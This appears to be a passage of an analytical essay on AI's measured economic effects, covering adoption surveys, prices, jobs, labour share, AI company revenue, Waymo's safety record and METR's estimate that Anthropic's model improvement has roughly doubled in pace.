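The paper describes AI use as growing rapidly among consumers and firms, although most firms still use it lightly or not at all. According to older surveys in Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, about 18% of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, and about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. These figures are compatible because the first counts all firms equally, whatever their size, and some people use AI at work although their employer has no plans for it.

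Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical American firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found adoption "widespread but shallow". The executives thought AI had made their firms more productive and expected larger gains, especially in finance and highly skilled services. Measured gains were smaller than they perceived, and seemed to come more from new products and higher demand than from lower costs. Such gains could take longer to appear in the statistics, because doing the same work with fewer people raises output per hour immediately, while a new product takes time to find buyers.

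#### Prices

AI has so far pushed some prices up. Data centres need so many memory chips and other components that suppliers can't keep up, and Carollo and colleagues say component prices may rise further for a time. Software has become more expensive too, perhaps partly because it now includes AI features. Together, these increases were large enough to raise overall inflation.

These price rises are a sign of construction. If AI were making services much cheaper to produce, the prices of those services should eventually fall. The paper mentions that higher productivity could later restrain inflation. Overall inflation is a poor guide to which effect is stronger, since it also reflects energy prices, which had risen sharply by autumn 2026.

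#### Employment

The effects on jobs are small and mixed. Carollo and colleagues see some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, but think most of the transition is still to come.

Later job figures are weaker, though AI isn't the only possible reason. Mutikani (2026) reports in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that American employers added an average of 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter and cut jobs in November. Mutikani suggests that the surge in productivity could explain why strong growth brought so few jobs. Total hours worked didn't change in the third quarter, while output grew quickly. But hours have grown by only 0.4% a year since 2019, so slow growth in hours isn't new.

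Labour's share of income is a more useful indicator than output because, in Korinek and Suh's model, it falls steeply as full automation approaches, while output changes much less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the share at 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year, output per hour rose by 2.4%, while hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose by 0.7%. Profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7%.

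The record low in labour's share of income might be an early sign of automation, but other things can also lower the share, such as a shortage that lets chip sellers charge more. The record could also be the latest point in a long, slow decline. The evidence for automation would be much stronger if the share were falling fastest in the industries that use AI most. In manufacturing, output per hour fell slightly over the year.

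#### Productivity

Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent rise in productivity growth mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects because, like earlier general-purpose technologies, it is spreading widely, leading to further inventions, and continuing to improve. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*, also expects a boost later and thinks businesses will be eager to announce it when it comes.

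Most of the paper's analysis predates the strong third quarter, but the new data weaken its conclusion only slightly. Productivity grew 2.4% over the whole year, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a preliminary figure of 2.1%. One quarter near 5% is not hard to explain without AI or some other large change, but several more would be.

### What company revenue measures

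AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than the economy. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate that would increase it eightfold in a year.

This apparent acceleration in total revenue could have occurred without any company's growth rate rising. Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose OpenAI starts with 90% of the total and grows 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic starts with 10% and grows tenfold. The total then grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because Anthropic's share keeps rising. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it accounts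 for most of the revenue.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), but OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year before, but it made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

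The size of OpenAI's revenue depends on the accounting method. In September, news outlets widely reported an annualised figure of $70 billion. Axios later explained, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), that this figure had been adjusted to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If a customer pays a partner $100 and the partner passes on $70, revenue is $100 under this method and $70 if only the amount passed on is counted.

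Quarterly revenue at the chipmaker Nvidia doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, of which data centres supplied about 93%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The total is more than eleven times OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. Nvidia's sales measure how much computing power companies are buying, and so how much demand they expect, but not what anyone has achieved with the chips. Adding the two companies' revenues would count some money twice, because part of what OpenAI's customers pay goes towards chips.

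Revenue measures what customers pay, which can differ a lot from what they gain. If OpenAI halved its prices and its customers used twice as much, its revenue would stay the same. Todd expects prices to be lower than the value of the work, because companies compete with models that anyone can download. People who use a free version bring in no subscription revenue.

Revenue also doesn't reflect models that companies haven't released. The model behind OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts was unreleased. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. An unreleased model can help its developer with research, but it earns nothing from customers. AI revenue could therefore stay flat while capabilities rise quickly, then jump when a company releases the models it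 has held back.

### Waymo

Driverless cars show how slowly a machine can spread after it passes people on an important measure. Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver up to June 2026, and found that the cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

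Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week. At an assumed price of $20 a ride, the company would take in about $520 million a year, less than 0.002% of American GDP. Most of the safety gain wouldn't appear in GDP. Preventing a crash spares people injury, but it also reduces paid work for hospitals and repair shops.

Waymo's cars were safer on average, but they weren't good enough for every road. In November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix, as Carscoops reports in *Waymo Issues Two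 Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

Injury crashes per mile is a good measure of safety, but a driver also has to understand roadworks and obey the police. A car that is far better than people at avoiding collisions can still be worse at these tasks, and a regulator may restrict it because of its weakest skill. The freeway ban also shows that adoption needn't be steady. If Waymo fixes the problem and regulators agree, freeway rides will quickly go from zero to many, long after the cars became safer than people.

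### AI research at Anthropic

Any large effect of AI would probably appear first at the companies that make it, because their staff know the tools well, can use models that nobody else has, and do much of their work on computers. METR studied one of these companies from August 12 to October 29, 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff examined Anthropic's benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. The team was equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't test those models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

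Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

#### The estimate

METR's main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, for example about how task difficulty varies, give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

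The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later improvement look larger. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum.

At twice the old pace, AI makes two years of progress in one. This is a change in the growth rate rather than a one-time jump, but the public data alone leave more room for doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and then returned to the old pace. The scores of newer, unreleased models, which outside observers cannot see, make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

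#### How much of it comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

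In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, a much larger speed-up than the company's progress suggests. METR regards this as very loose evidence because staff voted with emoji reactions in a chat program. But Cotra (2026), who took no part in her METR colleagues' study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling progress would require a speed-up of roughly ten times.

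Her argument has three steps. First, AI improves through better software and more computing power for training. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress and computing power kept growing at its old rate, software progress would have to triple for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally in research, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary speed-up grows over time.

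The result depends heavily on the inputs. If total progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the first two steps give a speed-up of just over three instead of nine. If labour has a weight of 70% in research instead of 50%, tripling software progress takes less than five times as much labour. The agreement between Cotra's estimate and the staff polls may be a coincidence.

Even at a company that uses AI as heavily as Anthropic, a large speed-up of individual work seems to become a much smaller speed-up of the final product, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. Cotra warns that the speed-up could compound, and that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.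 But the index measures tasks with clear answers, and AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

#### The redactions

METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but readers can't check those conclusions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

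Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

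### How the effect shrinks between a task and the economy

Estimates of how much AI helps with software and research vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer at the company contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a May survey by METR (2026), people's median estimates were that AI tools had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold.

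| Measure | Reported increase |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own speed | 12-fold |
| Lines of code per Anthropic engineer | 8-fold |
| Speed reported in METR's survey | 3-fold |
| Value reported in METR's survey | 1.4- to 2-fold |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | about 2-fold |

Measures of activity are generally higher than measures of results, although the rows cover different people and periods and so aren't steps in one calculation. People can also misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In METR's experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but thought it had made them faster. METR (2026) thinks AI probably speeds up such programmers more now, but its follow-up experiment is only very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who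 took part, and it couldn't reliably time programmers who ran several AI agents at once.

### Three explanations of the gap

AI solves research problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, but national productivity is growing at about its post-war average. The tasks people still do may limit what firms can gain, too few firms may use AI for much of their work, or the gains may not show up in the statistics.

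Slow adoption is enough to explain the national figures. Korinek and colleagues at Anthropic estimated that people did about 1.4% of all American work with AI in mid-2026. If AI had made that work 2.2 times as productive, as in their extreme scenario, the whole economy would have gained at most about 1.7%, or half a percentage point a year since the launch of ChatGPT. Ordinary changes in productivity growth could easily hide a gain of that size. A much larger effect would be surprising at this level of use, however capable the models are.

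The tasks that people still have to do explain more about the places where AI is already in heavy use. At Anthropic, computing power and judgment limit research, as well as programming speed. These weak links can also slow adoption, because a firm has little reason to reorganise around AI if a person still has to do the slowest step. Low adoption in a survey may therefore be an effect of weak links.

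Poor measurement is the least convincing explanation for the whole gap. The national accounts miss free services and many improvements in quality, and Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound for the missing growth in 2025 was 4 percentage points. But saved labour is easier to measure. If firms had used AI to replace a large part of their paid work, total hours would have fallen sharply or recorded output would have risen, and neither has happened on that scale. Unmeasured quality improvements could still be large in software and research, where prices are a poor measure of quality.

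Better data could distinguish between the three explanations. The most useful data would compare firms that use AI for a large share of their work with similar firms that don't.

| Data | If human tasks are the limit | If adoption is slow | If measurement is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output per hour at firms that use AI heavily | Rises a little | Rises a lot | Rises a little |
| Time and money spent on the steps people still do | Takes up a growing share | Falls with other costs | No clear pattern |
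| Independent tests of the quality of firms' work | Little improvement | Large improvement at heavy users | Large improvement that output figures miss |
| National productivity as more firms use AI heavily | Stays close to trend | Speeds up | Stays close to trend |

To collect such data, statisticians would have to ask what share of each task people do with AI, instead of whether a firm uses AI. They would also need to follow the same firms for several years, because productive firms may adopt AI earlier, and adopters would then look more productive even if AI had no effect. For the quality tests, specialists could assess samples of legal, medical or software work from before and after a firm adopted AI, without knowing which was which. AI developers could supply some of the best evidence from their own offices, but they have the strongest commercial reasons to keep it secret.
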